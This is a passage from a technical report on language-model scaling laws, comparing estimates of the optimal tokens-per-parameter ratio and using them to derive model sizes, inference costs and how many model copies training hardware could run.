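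In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters at Meta. Their fit of this formula gave $E = 1.75$, $A = 500$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 710$ and $\beta = 0.31$. With these constants, a budget of $10^{21}$ FLOP gives the following models.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
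| 0.3 billion | 556 billion | 1,850 | 0.656 | 0.162 | 2.57 |
| 1 billion | 167 billion | 167 | 0.436 | 0.236 | 2.42 |
| 3 billion | 56 billion | 19 | 0.300 | 0.332 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion | 17 billion | 1.7 | 0.199 | 0.481 | 2.43 |
| 30 billion | 5.6 billion | 0.2 | 0.137 | 0.677 | 2.56 |

The best model has about 3 billion parameters and 19 tokens for each. To find this point without a table, put $D = C/6N$ into the formula and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. The result is

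$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In words, 1% more parameters must lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens would. The model with 3 billion parameters passes this test almost exactly: $0.34 \times 0.300$ and $0.31 \times 0.332$ are both about 0.10. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

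and dividing one by the other gives the ratio:

$$\frac{D}{N} = \frac{1}{G^{2}}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

As in the law of Kaplan and colleagues, equal exponents give the same ratio at every budget. If $\alpha$ is larger, the size penalty shrinks faster than the data penalty as models grow, so the ratio has to rise to keep the two in balance. If $\beta$ is larger, the ratio falls. With Meta's values of $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.31$, the ratio rises by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, or by about half over four orders of magnitude. If the two exponents were swapped, it would fall by a third over the same range. A difference of 0.03 is hard to measure, so the formula is much more reliable within the range of the experiments than far outside it.

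The curve is also very flat near its lowest point. By the same fit, a developer who picks twice the best ratio, or half of it, needs only about 4% more compute to reach the same loss. Being off by a factor of four requires 16% more, and by a factor of ten about 50% more. A rough ratio is therefore good enough for most planning. But the flatness also means that tiny errors in the measured losses can move the estimated lowest point a long way, which is part of the reason careful studies still disagree.

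### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The first widely used recommendation favoured large models. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The best ratio of tokens to parameters would therefore fall by a factor of about three with each tenfold increase in compute. They had found that large models learn more from each token, so it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off.

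By early 2022, most of the largest language models had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The largest dense model, MT-NLG, had 530 billion parameters and trained on about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best proportions in three ways. First, they used the training curves to find the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Second, they drew isoFLOP profiles at nine budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Third, they fitted the loss formula to all the final losses.

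| Estimate | Best parameters grow as | Best tokens grow as | Change in ratio per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | $C^{0.73}$ | $C^{0.27}$ | × 0.35 |
| Chinchilla, training curves | $C^{0.50}$ | $C^{0.50}$ | × 1.0 |
| Chinchilla, isoFLOP profiles | $C^{0.49}$ | $C^{0.51}$ | × 1.05 |
| Chinchilla, loss formula | $C^{0.46}$ | $C^{0.54}$ | × 1.2 |

In all three methods, the optimal number of parameters and amount of training data grow at about the same rate. The familiar ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the training curves, which give an optimal ratio of 20 for a model with 400 million parameters, 20.5 for one with 10 billion and 21 for one with a trillion.

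This also changes the data estimate in Cotra's report, which assumes that data grows as $N^{0.8}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponents from Kaplan and colleagues imply $N^{0.37}$, and those from Chinchilla imply roughly $N^{1}$. At 20 datapoints per parameter, her central model, which has $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, needs $6 \times 10^{15}$ datapoints, about nine times as many as she assumed.

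DeepMind tested the prediction with one large training run, using the same amount of compute for Chinchilla as for Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on nearly all the other benchmarks DeepMind tried.

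That is strong evidence against a ratio of one, but much weaker evidence on whether 20 is better than 40, because nobody trained a third model at that budget. The methods had put the best size for Gopher's compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the top of that range partly because their supply of text was limited. With the same compute, they could have trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter.

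### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' results to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during training, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest value just as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and took many of their losses from the middle of a run, when the rate was still high. Those losses were worse than a short run would have produced with a schedule matched to its length. The error was largest at small budgets, where the best runs are short, so smaller models trained for longer appeared to be the best use of those budgets. The error shrank as budgets grew, which made the best model size appear to increase too quickly with budget.

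That explanation is plausible, but probably not the main one. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reproduced the Kaplan result and then removed its causes one at a time. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the model's last layer, used a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and not tuned the optimiser separately for each size. Correcting these three problems produced the Chinchilla exponents, and careful lowering of the learning rate was not essential. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, later obtained a matching exponent from their own transformer runs.

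*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the discrepancy between the two laws to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. As the full count grows 173-fold, from 5.2 million to 902 million parameters, the count without embeddings grows about 2,450-fold. If the optimal number of tokens also grows 173-fold, as it does under the Chinchilla rule, compute without embeddings grows about 425,000-fold, and the optimal size appears to follow $C^{0.60}$ when the true exponent is 0.50. The omission also shifts the apparent optimum, which steepens the curve further.

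These explanations overlap, and they all concern small models. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the Chinchilla models had more than 500 million. The Chinchilla result is the one to use for a large model.

#### Repairing the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla paper's loss formula gave 0.46 as the exponent for parameters, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. In a 2024 replication, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues pointed out that an interval this narrow would require over 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. They refitted the formula to the original measurements and got a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The earlier value of 60 at Gopher's budget was therefore the result of a bad fit.

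Such mistakes are easy to make. Videau and colleagues describe fitting these formulas as fragile, because very different sets of constants match the losses almost equally well and the fitting software often stops too early.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the model sizes DeepMind reported are mostly 6 to 8% higher than a standard count gives, and 18% higher for one model (1,266 million parameters against 1,073 million). A uniform error of 7% would change a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to about 21.5, which is too small a change to matter.

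### Larger budgets

Training Chinchilla took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Meta used more than sixty times that to train Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released in July 2024. It chose the model's size using its own scaling experiments, which put the best ratio at about 40 tokens per parameter for $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The finished model was trained on 38.5 tokens per parameter.

This may mean that the best ratio rises with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size grew slightly more slowly at their highest budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large models. But Meta also used different text and a different training method from DeepMind, and either could have shifted the ratio. Meta's ratio of 40 is also an extrapolation from much smaller runs.

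Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, argue firmly for a rising ratio. They trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and concluded that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong shape. It has the data penalty shrink at the same rate for models of every size. In their replacement, the Farseer law, that rate depends on the number of parameters:

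$$L(N,D) = U(N) + \frac{B(N)}{D^{A(N)}}$$

$U$, $B$ and $A$ are functions of model size, with nine constants among them. The formula's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula, on six test models outside the range of the fit, including one with 25 billion parameters. According to Li and colleagues, 20 tokens per parameter is right only between about $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP, and the best ratio rises steadily as compute increases beyond that range.

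They add that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 fit this pattern. This is weak support because developers often train a smaller model on more tokens than is optimal so that it is cheaper to run.

#### The same runs, read three ways

Li and colleagues published their measurements, and Videau and colleagues used 404 of the runs to test a simpler change to the formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

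When $k$ is below one, extra data helps a large model more than a small one, which the Chinchilla formula rules out. The power $k$ doesn't change how the optimum is calculated, because the values that minimize the bracket also minimize any positive power of it. But it does change the fitted constants, and therefore the ratio. On the Farseer runs, $k$ was 0.41 and the best ratio fell with compute, as $C^{-0.11}$. In two further estimates, which used only the local slopes of the measured losses and assumed no overall formula, the ratio fell slightly faster. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same runs, gave a ratio that rose very slowly.

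At $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, and the rest give 20 to 40. This budget is much further beyond the data than the one order of magnitude Videau and colleagues describe. The grid stops at $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and even the largest of the extra test runs can't have used more than about $7 \times 10^{22}$.

The falling curves are also strange within the measured range. If they reach 20 to 40 tokens per parameter at $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, they must pass through roughly 50 to 140 at the largest budget in the grid, far above the 20 that Li and colleagues report for only slightly smaller budgets.

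*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) offers a third reading. It proposes on theoretical grounds that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both exactly one third, so the best model size grows as the square root of compute and the ratio stays constant. The paper reports good agreement with both the Chinchilla and Farseer data. Researchers have now used one set of runs to support a rising, a falling and a constant ratio.

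Meta's own grid is inconclusive. The formula with $k$ gives a rising ratio, with its published constants implying roughly 27 tokens per parameter at $10^{19}$ FLOP and 38 at $10^{21}$. Those constants are rounded, so either figure could be off by a third. The Chinchilla formula gave 19 for the same runs at $10^{21}$. If the rise continued to $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the ratio would reach about 80. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture, and note that badly tuned learning rates or batch sizes could also skew it.

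The additive formula seems to be wrong when a model has far too much or far too little data for its size. Two groups found this independently, and the errors form a clear pattern. But no one has published an isoFLOP profile anywhere near $10^{25}$ FLOP, and only that would show where the lowest point is. In the meantime, 40 tokens per parameter is a sensible choice for a large dense model. If the best ratio is actually 20 or 80, choosing 40 wastes about 4% of the compute.

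### Mixture-of-experts models

Sparsity changes the ratio of tokens to parameters more reliably than scale does. In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple drew isoFLOP profiles for mixture-of-experts models with different shares of inactive experts. At a fixed training budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total number of parameters rose and the best number of *active* parameters fell.

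The extra inactive parameters let a model store more, so it can make do with fewer active ones, and the savings go into more text. Because compute is six times active parameters times tokens, the ratio depends on the square of the active count:

$$\frac{D}{N_{\text{active}}} = \frac{C}{6\,N_{\text{active}}^{2}}$$

If the best number of active parameters halves, the model gets twice as many tokens and the ratio quadruples. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) confirmed the pattern with new runs at five budgets. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and a lower loss.

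The size of the effect is less certain. The curves in Abnar and colleagues suggest that the best ratio is about three times the dense one at 8x sparsity and about six times at 30x, but these are readings from a graph. These multipliers give 60 and 120 tokens per active parameter if the dense ratio is 20, or 120 and 240 if it is 40, as for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer who uses them to plan a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP is extrapolating from experiments around $10^{20}$ FLOP.

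Abnar and colleagues found that a sparser model did worse on reading-comprehension tasks than a denser one with the same loss. They suspect that such tasks benefit from more computation per token.

### Other data and other designs

Changing the text or the architecture can change the ratio as much as sparsity does. The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, also affects it. If a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter and each token covers four bytes of text, switching to a tokenizer that covers five bytes per token lowers the ratio to 16 for the same text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) therefore measures data in bytes and treats the compression rate as a separate variable.

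The ratio also depends on the length of the training texts, because attention uses a larger share of the compute on longer texts. Beck and colleagues trained transformers on passages of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens and found that the best model got smaller as the passages got longer. They also tested xLSTM, a design whose compute per token does not depend on text length. Its best models were larger than the best transformers at the same compute and used a similar number of tokens, so their ratio of tokens to parameters was lower.

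The units of a spiking language model communicate in brief pulses, somewhat as neurons do. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) derived the best ratio of tokens to parameters from small runs, then trained a spiking model at $10^{20}$ FLOP. The model had 2.44 billion parameters and was trained on 7.1 billion tokens, or 2.9 tokens per parameter. Its loss was 2.76, close to the predicted 2.74.

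Outside ordinary text, studies differ on whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studied models that predict the forces between atoms and found that parameters and data should grow about equally, as in Chinchilla. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) studied models trained on written descriptions of molecules and found that the best ratio fell steadily as compute rose from $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP. Those budgets are tiny, but the result suggests that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may not hold for a new kind of data.

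### What developers actually use

Epoch AI has collected the training details of released models up to July 2025. This selection shows how widely their ratios vary.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 20 | 20 |
| BLOOM-176B | July 2022 | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 2.2 | 2.2 |
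| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | $8.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 29 | 29 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 19 | 19 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 214 | 214 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 26 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 248 | 248 |
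| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | about $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 484 | 16 |

Most of these ratios are weak evidence about which ratio is best. Meta trained both Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the smaller one has ten times the ratio because it has a tenth of the parameters. Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B were likewise each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so their ratios differ because their sizes do. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed *training* budget, and a developer who expects many users must also pay for inference.

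The very large dense models are more informative, because training them was so expensive that their developers had good reason to get the ratio right. Falcon-180B, Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1-405B were trained on 19 to 39 tokens per parameter, roughly the optimum found in the experiments.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, which is the relevant figure because the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Its ratio of 22 tokens per total parameter is close to the Chinchilla ratio only by coincidence. Kimi K2 has about 31x sparsity and was trained on 484 tokens per active parameter, two to four times the 120 to 240 that the multiplier of six would imply. Either its developer overtrained it or the multiplier is too low.

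### Ratios to use

The ranges below are judgements based on how far the different fits and extrapolations spread, and they have no exact statistical meaning.

| Kind of model | Training FLOP | Tokens per active parameter | Plausible range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ | 20 | 15 to 40 | Fairly high: several groups measured it directly, though one reading of the Farseer runs gives more |
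| Dense | $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | 20 | 15 to 50 | Moderate to high: Chinchilla beat Gopher clearly, but nobody tested nearby ratios |
| Dense | about $4 \times 10^{25}$ | 40 | 20 to 80 | Moderate: extrapolated from much smaller runs |
| Mixture-of-experts, 8x sparsity | $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ | 60 | 40 to 120 | Moderate: the direction is well established, the multiplier is not |
| Mixture-of-experts, 8x sparsity | above $10^{25}$ | 120 | 60 to 240 | Low: combines an extrapolated ratio with an uncertain multiplier |
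| Mixture-of-experts, 30x sparsity | above $10^{25}$ | 240 | 100 to 500 | Low, for the same reasons |
| Other architectures or kinds of data | any | no default | 3 or less to over 100 | None without new isoFLOP runs |

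## From a training budget to a parameter count

With a ratio of tokens to parameters, a developer can turn a training budget directly into a model size. Call the ratio $r$, so that $D = rN$. Putting this into $C = 6ND$ gives $C = 6rN^2$, and solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}}$$

For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ is the number of active parameters. The developer with $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for training would have built a model with 290 billion parameters at one token per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter ($r = 20$), the same budget trains a model with 65 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens.

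Because of the square root, a budget 100 times larger allows only 10 times the parameters, trained on 10 times as much text. The square root also makes $N$ less sensitive to errors in $r$. A twentyfold error in $r$ changes $N$ by a factor of about 4.5, and choosing $r = 40$ instead of 20 makes the model 29% smaller.

| Training FLOP | $r = 1$ | $r = 20$ | $r = 40$ | $r = 120$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
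| $10^{24}$ | 408 billion | 91 billion | 65 billion | 37 billion |
| $10^{26}$ | 4.1 trillion | 913 billion | 645 billion | 373 billion |
| $10^{27}$ | 12.9 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

The 20 and 40 columns are for dense models, and the 120 column is for large mixture-of-experts models with 8x sparsity. At that sparsity, a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters has over 9 trillion parameters in total.

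Reading down a column assumes that the best ratio stays the same as budgets grow. If it rises from 20 at $10^{24}$ FLOP to 40 at $10^{26}$, the larger budget supports 7 times as many parameters instead of 10 times. A slower rise has a smaller effect. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* projects from its isoFLOP profiles that a model with one trillion parameters would be optimal at $1.59 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and one with ten trillion at $1.75 \times 10^{28}$. With $r$ fixed at 20, the formula gives 1.15 trillion and 12.1 trillion parameters for those budgets, 15% and 21% above the paper's projections.

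### Checks against known models

Most of the budgets below come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which lists parameters, tokens and training compute for several model families. The last column gives $C/6N^2$, the ratio at which the formula returns the model's actual size. Sizes are in billions of parameters. For Trinity Large, the only mixture-of-experts model here, the size counts only active parameters.

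| Model | Training FLOP | Actual size | Formula, $r = 1$ | Formula, $r = 20$ | Ratio that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ | 175 | 229 | 51 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | $5.46 \times 10^{23}$ | 280 | 302 | 67 | 1.2 |
| LaMDA | $5.54 \times 10^{23}$ | 137 | 304 | 68 | 4.9 |
| Chinchilla | $5.63 \times 10^{23}$ | 70 | 306 | 68 | 19 |
| PaLM | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 540 | 645 | 144 | 1.4 |
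| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 405 | 2,517 | 563 | 39 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.7 | 248 | 56 | 21,000 |
| Trinity Large | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 13 | 470 | 105 | 1,300 |

The last column does not test the formula, because most of these training totals were themselves calculated as $6ND$. A fairer test is to guess the size from the budget alone. In 2021, a forecaster using $r = 1$ would have come within about 30% for GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, but would have been wrong by a factor of 2.2 for LaMDA and 4.4 for Chinchilla. A budget is a poor guide to size unless the ratio is also known, since Gopher, LaMDA and Chinchilla had budgets within 3% of each other, yet the largest has four times as many parameters as the smallest.

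Dewey's 2021 formula predicts 127 billion parameters for GPT-3, which is 27% too low, while $r = 1$ gives a figure 31% too high. Dewey's formula needs four constants from Kaplan and colleagues but is only slightly more accurate here.

For Llama 3.1 405B, $r = 40$ gives 398 billion parameters, within 2% of the actual size. That match isn't independent evidence, because the 40 comes from the experiments Meta used to choose the size. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), those experiments gave an estimate of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta chose 405 billion because the loss curves were so flat near their lowest points that small changes in size barely affected the loss.

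Meta also extrapolated a long way. Its largest experiments used $10^{22}$ FLOP, 3,800 times less than the final run. The paper gives the fitted rule for the best number of tokens as $0.29\,C^{0.53}$, but at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP these printed constants give about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would leave enough compute for 605 billion parameters. To get 16.55 trillion tokens, the exponent has to be about 0.538. Lowering the exponent by less than 0.01 therefore raises the recommended model size by about half.

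The formula greatly overestimates the sizes of Qwen3-1.7B and Trinity Large. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, estimates that Qwen3-1.7B took $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, more than GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many parameters. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Even at 240 tokens per active parameter, the highest default for such a sparse model, the formula gives 30 billion active parameters. The formula gives the right size for a developer who cares only about training cost. Many developers also care about inference cost, so it is a poor way to guess the size of somebody else's model.

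### From a parameter count back to a budget

Forecasters often work in the opposite direction, starting with a guess at how large a model must be and calculating the compute needed to train it, $C = 6rN^2$. Errors don't shrink in this direction. A twentyfold error in $r$ produces a twentyfold error in the compute budget, and a tenfold error in $N$ produces a hundredfold error.

A model with $10^{15}$ parameters, about one for each synapse in the human brain by the higher estimates, needs $6 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP to train at one token per parameter and $1.2 \times 10^{32}$ at 20. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the supply of chips might allow a training run of $9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of the decade, with a range from $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$. The budget at one token per parameter is just above that range, and the budget at 20 is 24 times its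 upper end. At 20 tokens per parameter, the central estimate would be enough to train a model with 87 trillion parameters. Cotra's central model has $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters and would need $5.4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP at one token per parameter, which is within the range, but $1.1 \times 10^{31}$ at 20, which is above it.

#### Dewey's brain-sized models

In *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, Dewey estimates that a model that could match the human brain on any task the brain can do in a second would have $2 \times 10^{12}$ to $2 \times 10^{16}$ parameters. He starts from a range of $10^{12}$ to $10^{16}$ parameters, which he gets by dividing his range for the brain's computation by 10 FLOP per parameter.

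The remaining factor of two comes from an assumption about how well trained the brain is. Dewey treats the brain as a model trained to convergence, meaning on so much data that more would no longer help. A developer with a limited budget stops long before that point and needs a larger model to reach the same loss. The law of Kaplan and colleagues shows how much larger. At the best balance for a given budget, the term for data is $\alpha_N/\alpha_D$ times the term for parameters. The sum of the two is then $1+\alpha_N/\alpha_D$ times what it would be with unlimited data. To cancel this, the number of parameters has to rise by a factor of

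$$\left(1+\frac{\alpha_N}{\alpha_D}\right)^{\alpha_D/\alpha_N}$$

This factor is 2 if the two exponents are equal and 2.25 if $\alpha_N$ is half of $\alpha_D$. Dewey uses 2.13 and notes that the choice makes little difference compared with a range of four orders of magnitude.

Dewey intends these figures as upper bounds. They assume that the brain's whole capacity is tuned to whichever task is being considered, which he calls conservative but highly unlikely. The genome holds only about 750 million bytes, so it can't specify each of the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses separately, and a much smaller model might do as well. On the other hand, every extra neuron uses energy and adds weight, so evolution would tend to favor small, heavily trained brains. The estimate also relies on Dewey's guess that longer reasoning is a chain of one-second steps. If some thinking doesn't break up that way, matching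 the brain for one second isn't enough.

At one token per parameter, training the smallest of these models would take $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The largest would take $2.4 \times 10^{33}$. Dewey expected that projects costing \$1 billion to \$100 billion could eventually reach $10^{28}$ to $10^{34}$ FLOP, so the whole range was affordable at this ratio. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest and largest models would need $4.8 \times 10^{26}$ and $4.8 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, and the latter is almost five times the compute of the biggest project he considered. Dewey added a note in 2022 saying that he hadn't checked how Chinchilla affected his estimates. For models trained on text, it puts only the top of the range out of reach.

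### What one forward pass costs

Because a forward pass takes $2N$ FLOP, the training budget also determines the cost of running the model:

$$2N = 2\sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}} \approx 0.82\sqrt{\frac{C}{r}}$$

At one token per parameter, inference takes $0.82\sqrt{C}$ FLOP per token, or roughly the square root of the training budget. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) give the same square root as a rule of thumb in the Epoch report *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They found it by plotting language models published since 2012, and they warn that models vary a lot around it. Their example is GPT-3, which took $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train and takes $3 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP for a single inference, meaning one forward pass, which handles one token. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 times as much compute as a single inference.

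The rule works because developers of older models increased model size and training text together, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters, $r$, not far from one. At higher ratios, it overstates the compute needed to run a model. One forward pass takes $0.18\sqrt{C}$ at $r = 20$, $0.13\sqrt{C}$ at $r = 40$ and $0.07\sqrt{C}$ at $r = 120$. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives $6.2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per forward pass, nearly eight times the actual $8.1 \times 10^{11}$. For Trinity Large, the estimate is 44 times too high.

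Dividing the training budget by the cost of a pass shows how much inference the same compute would buy:

$$\frac{C}{2N} = \frac{6rN^2}{2N} = 3rN$$

Since $rN$ is the number of training tokens, this is the same $3D$ at which lifetime inference uses as much compute as training. The developer who used $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train a 65-billion-parameter model, and reserved the same amount for inference, can process 3.9 trillion tokens with it.

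### How many copies the training hardware can run

When training ends, the developer has a large number of chips free. If training took $T$ seconds, the same chips could run the finished model at

$$\frac{3rN}{T}\ \text{tokens per second}$$

provided they do arithmetic as fast in inference as they did in training. Finnveden, in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, derives this expression and points out a consequence that may seem backwards: the larger the model, the more copies of it the developer can run. Each copy takes more compute, but a larger model also needs more training data, and processing that data in a reasonable time requires a larger cluster.

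The forecasting spreadsheet with 1.5 FLOP per parameter applies the same reasoning to a training budget of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. It assumes 20 tokens per parameter and multiplies the training compute by another 1.5 to allow for longer-horizon tasks. The budget is then $3 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 \times 20 \times N^2$, or $135N^2$, which gives a model with 471 billion parameters and $7.1 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per forward pass. Training takes $10^7$ seconds, a little under four months, so the hardware must average $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s. Dividing that by the FLOP per forward pass gives about 4.2 million tokens per second. If each task needs 10 tokens per second, the hardware can work on 424,000 tasks at once.

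With the standard 2 FLOP per parameter and no allowance for horizon, the budget would be $120N^2$. The model would have 500 billion parameters, and the hardware would run it at 3 million tokens per second. Spending a hundred times the budget over the same period would raise both the parameter count and the speed tenfold.

An estimate based on Meta's hardware is similar. For most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 chips each sustained about $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, 41% of their peak. Together they sustained $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, enough for 8.1 million tokens per second at $2N$ FLOP per token. The total is higher than in the spreadsheet mainly because Meta's cluster was about twice as fast.

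#### Reading is faster than writing

These figures assume that inference uses the chips as efficiently as training does. That is roughly true when a model reads, because the chips can process thousands of a document's tokens at once. Writing is less efficient because the model produces one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory.

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) measured the gap between reading and writing speed on a single server with four older AMD accelerators. The model has 284 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active. The server read long inputs at about 10,000 tokens per second with 16 requests running at once. It wrote 89 tokens per second for a single user and a total of 1,327 for 64 users, or about 21 each. Its best writing speed was about an eighth of its reading speed, although reading and writing take nearly the same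 number of operations per token.

If the spreadsheet's cluster slowed down by the same factor, it would generate about 550,000 tokens per second, enough for 55,000 tasks instead of 424,000. The factor differs between machines and programs, so this is only an illustration. Developers can recover some of the loss, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits for inference than in training.

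#### What counts as a copy

The number of copies depends as much on the assumed speed of each copy as on the hardware. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy guessed that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run perhaps a million copies of it, or somewhat fewer. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size or budget, but Epoch AI's comparisons imply about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter and $10^7$ seconds of training, that hardware could process 2.4 million tokens per second. A million copies would each run at 2.4 tokens per second, about half human reading speed. At 10 tokens per second each, the hardware could run 240,000 copies.

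Davidson also expected that the first AI able to replace all the human workers at an AI company could run as 100 million copies on its training hardware. If each copy runs at 10 tokens per second, the same calculation gives a training run of $3.3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, near the top of Epoch AI's range for 2030.

Finnveden makes a broader estimate. He assumes that the world's AI chips can deliver $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, that a quarter of them train one model for a year, and that they run at half their peak speed. Such a run would produce a model with 11 trillion parameters, and the same chips could then run it at 23 million tokens per second, or about 500,000 streams of 50 tokens per second. He treats this as a rough lower bound on how much output the world could produce with such a model. If a smaller training run were enough, the world would have plenty of other chips to run copies on.

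All of these estimates count tokens, and the same number of tokens completes fewer tasks if the model needs more of them for each task. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that a developer can serve fewer models at once if they use more compute per request to improve their answers. If every task took a hundred parallel attempts, the spreadsheet's 424,000 tasks would fall to about 4,200.

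*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* gives a deliberately rough estimate in dollars. It supposes that a company has \$15 million worth of compute per hour, and that the first AI to match top experts costs \$3,000 an hour to run, ten times what an expert is paid. The company could then run 5,000 such AIs. Since an AI can work about four times as many hours as a person, they would do the work of 20,000 people, compared with the tens or hundreds of millions in earlier forecasts. The paper also predicts that the shortage will be brief, because a fiftyfold yearly gain in efficiency would raise the total to the equivalent of a million people within a year.

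### Common mistakes

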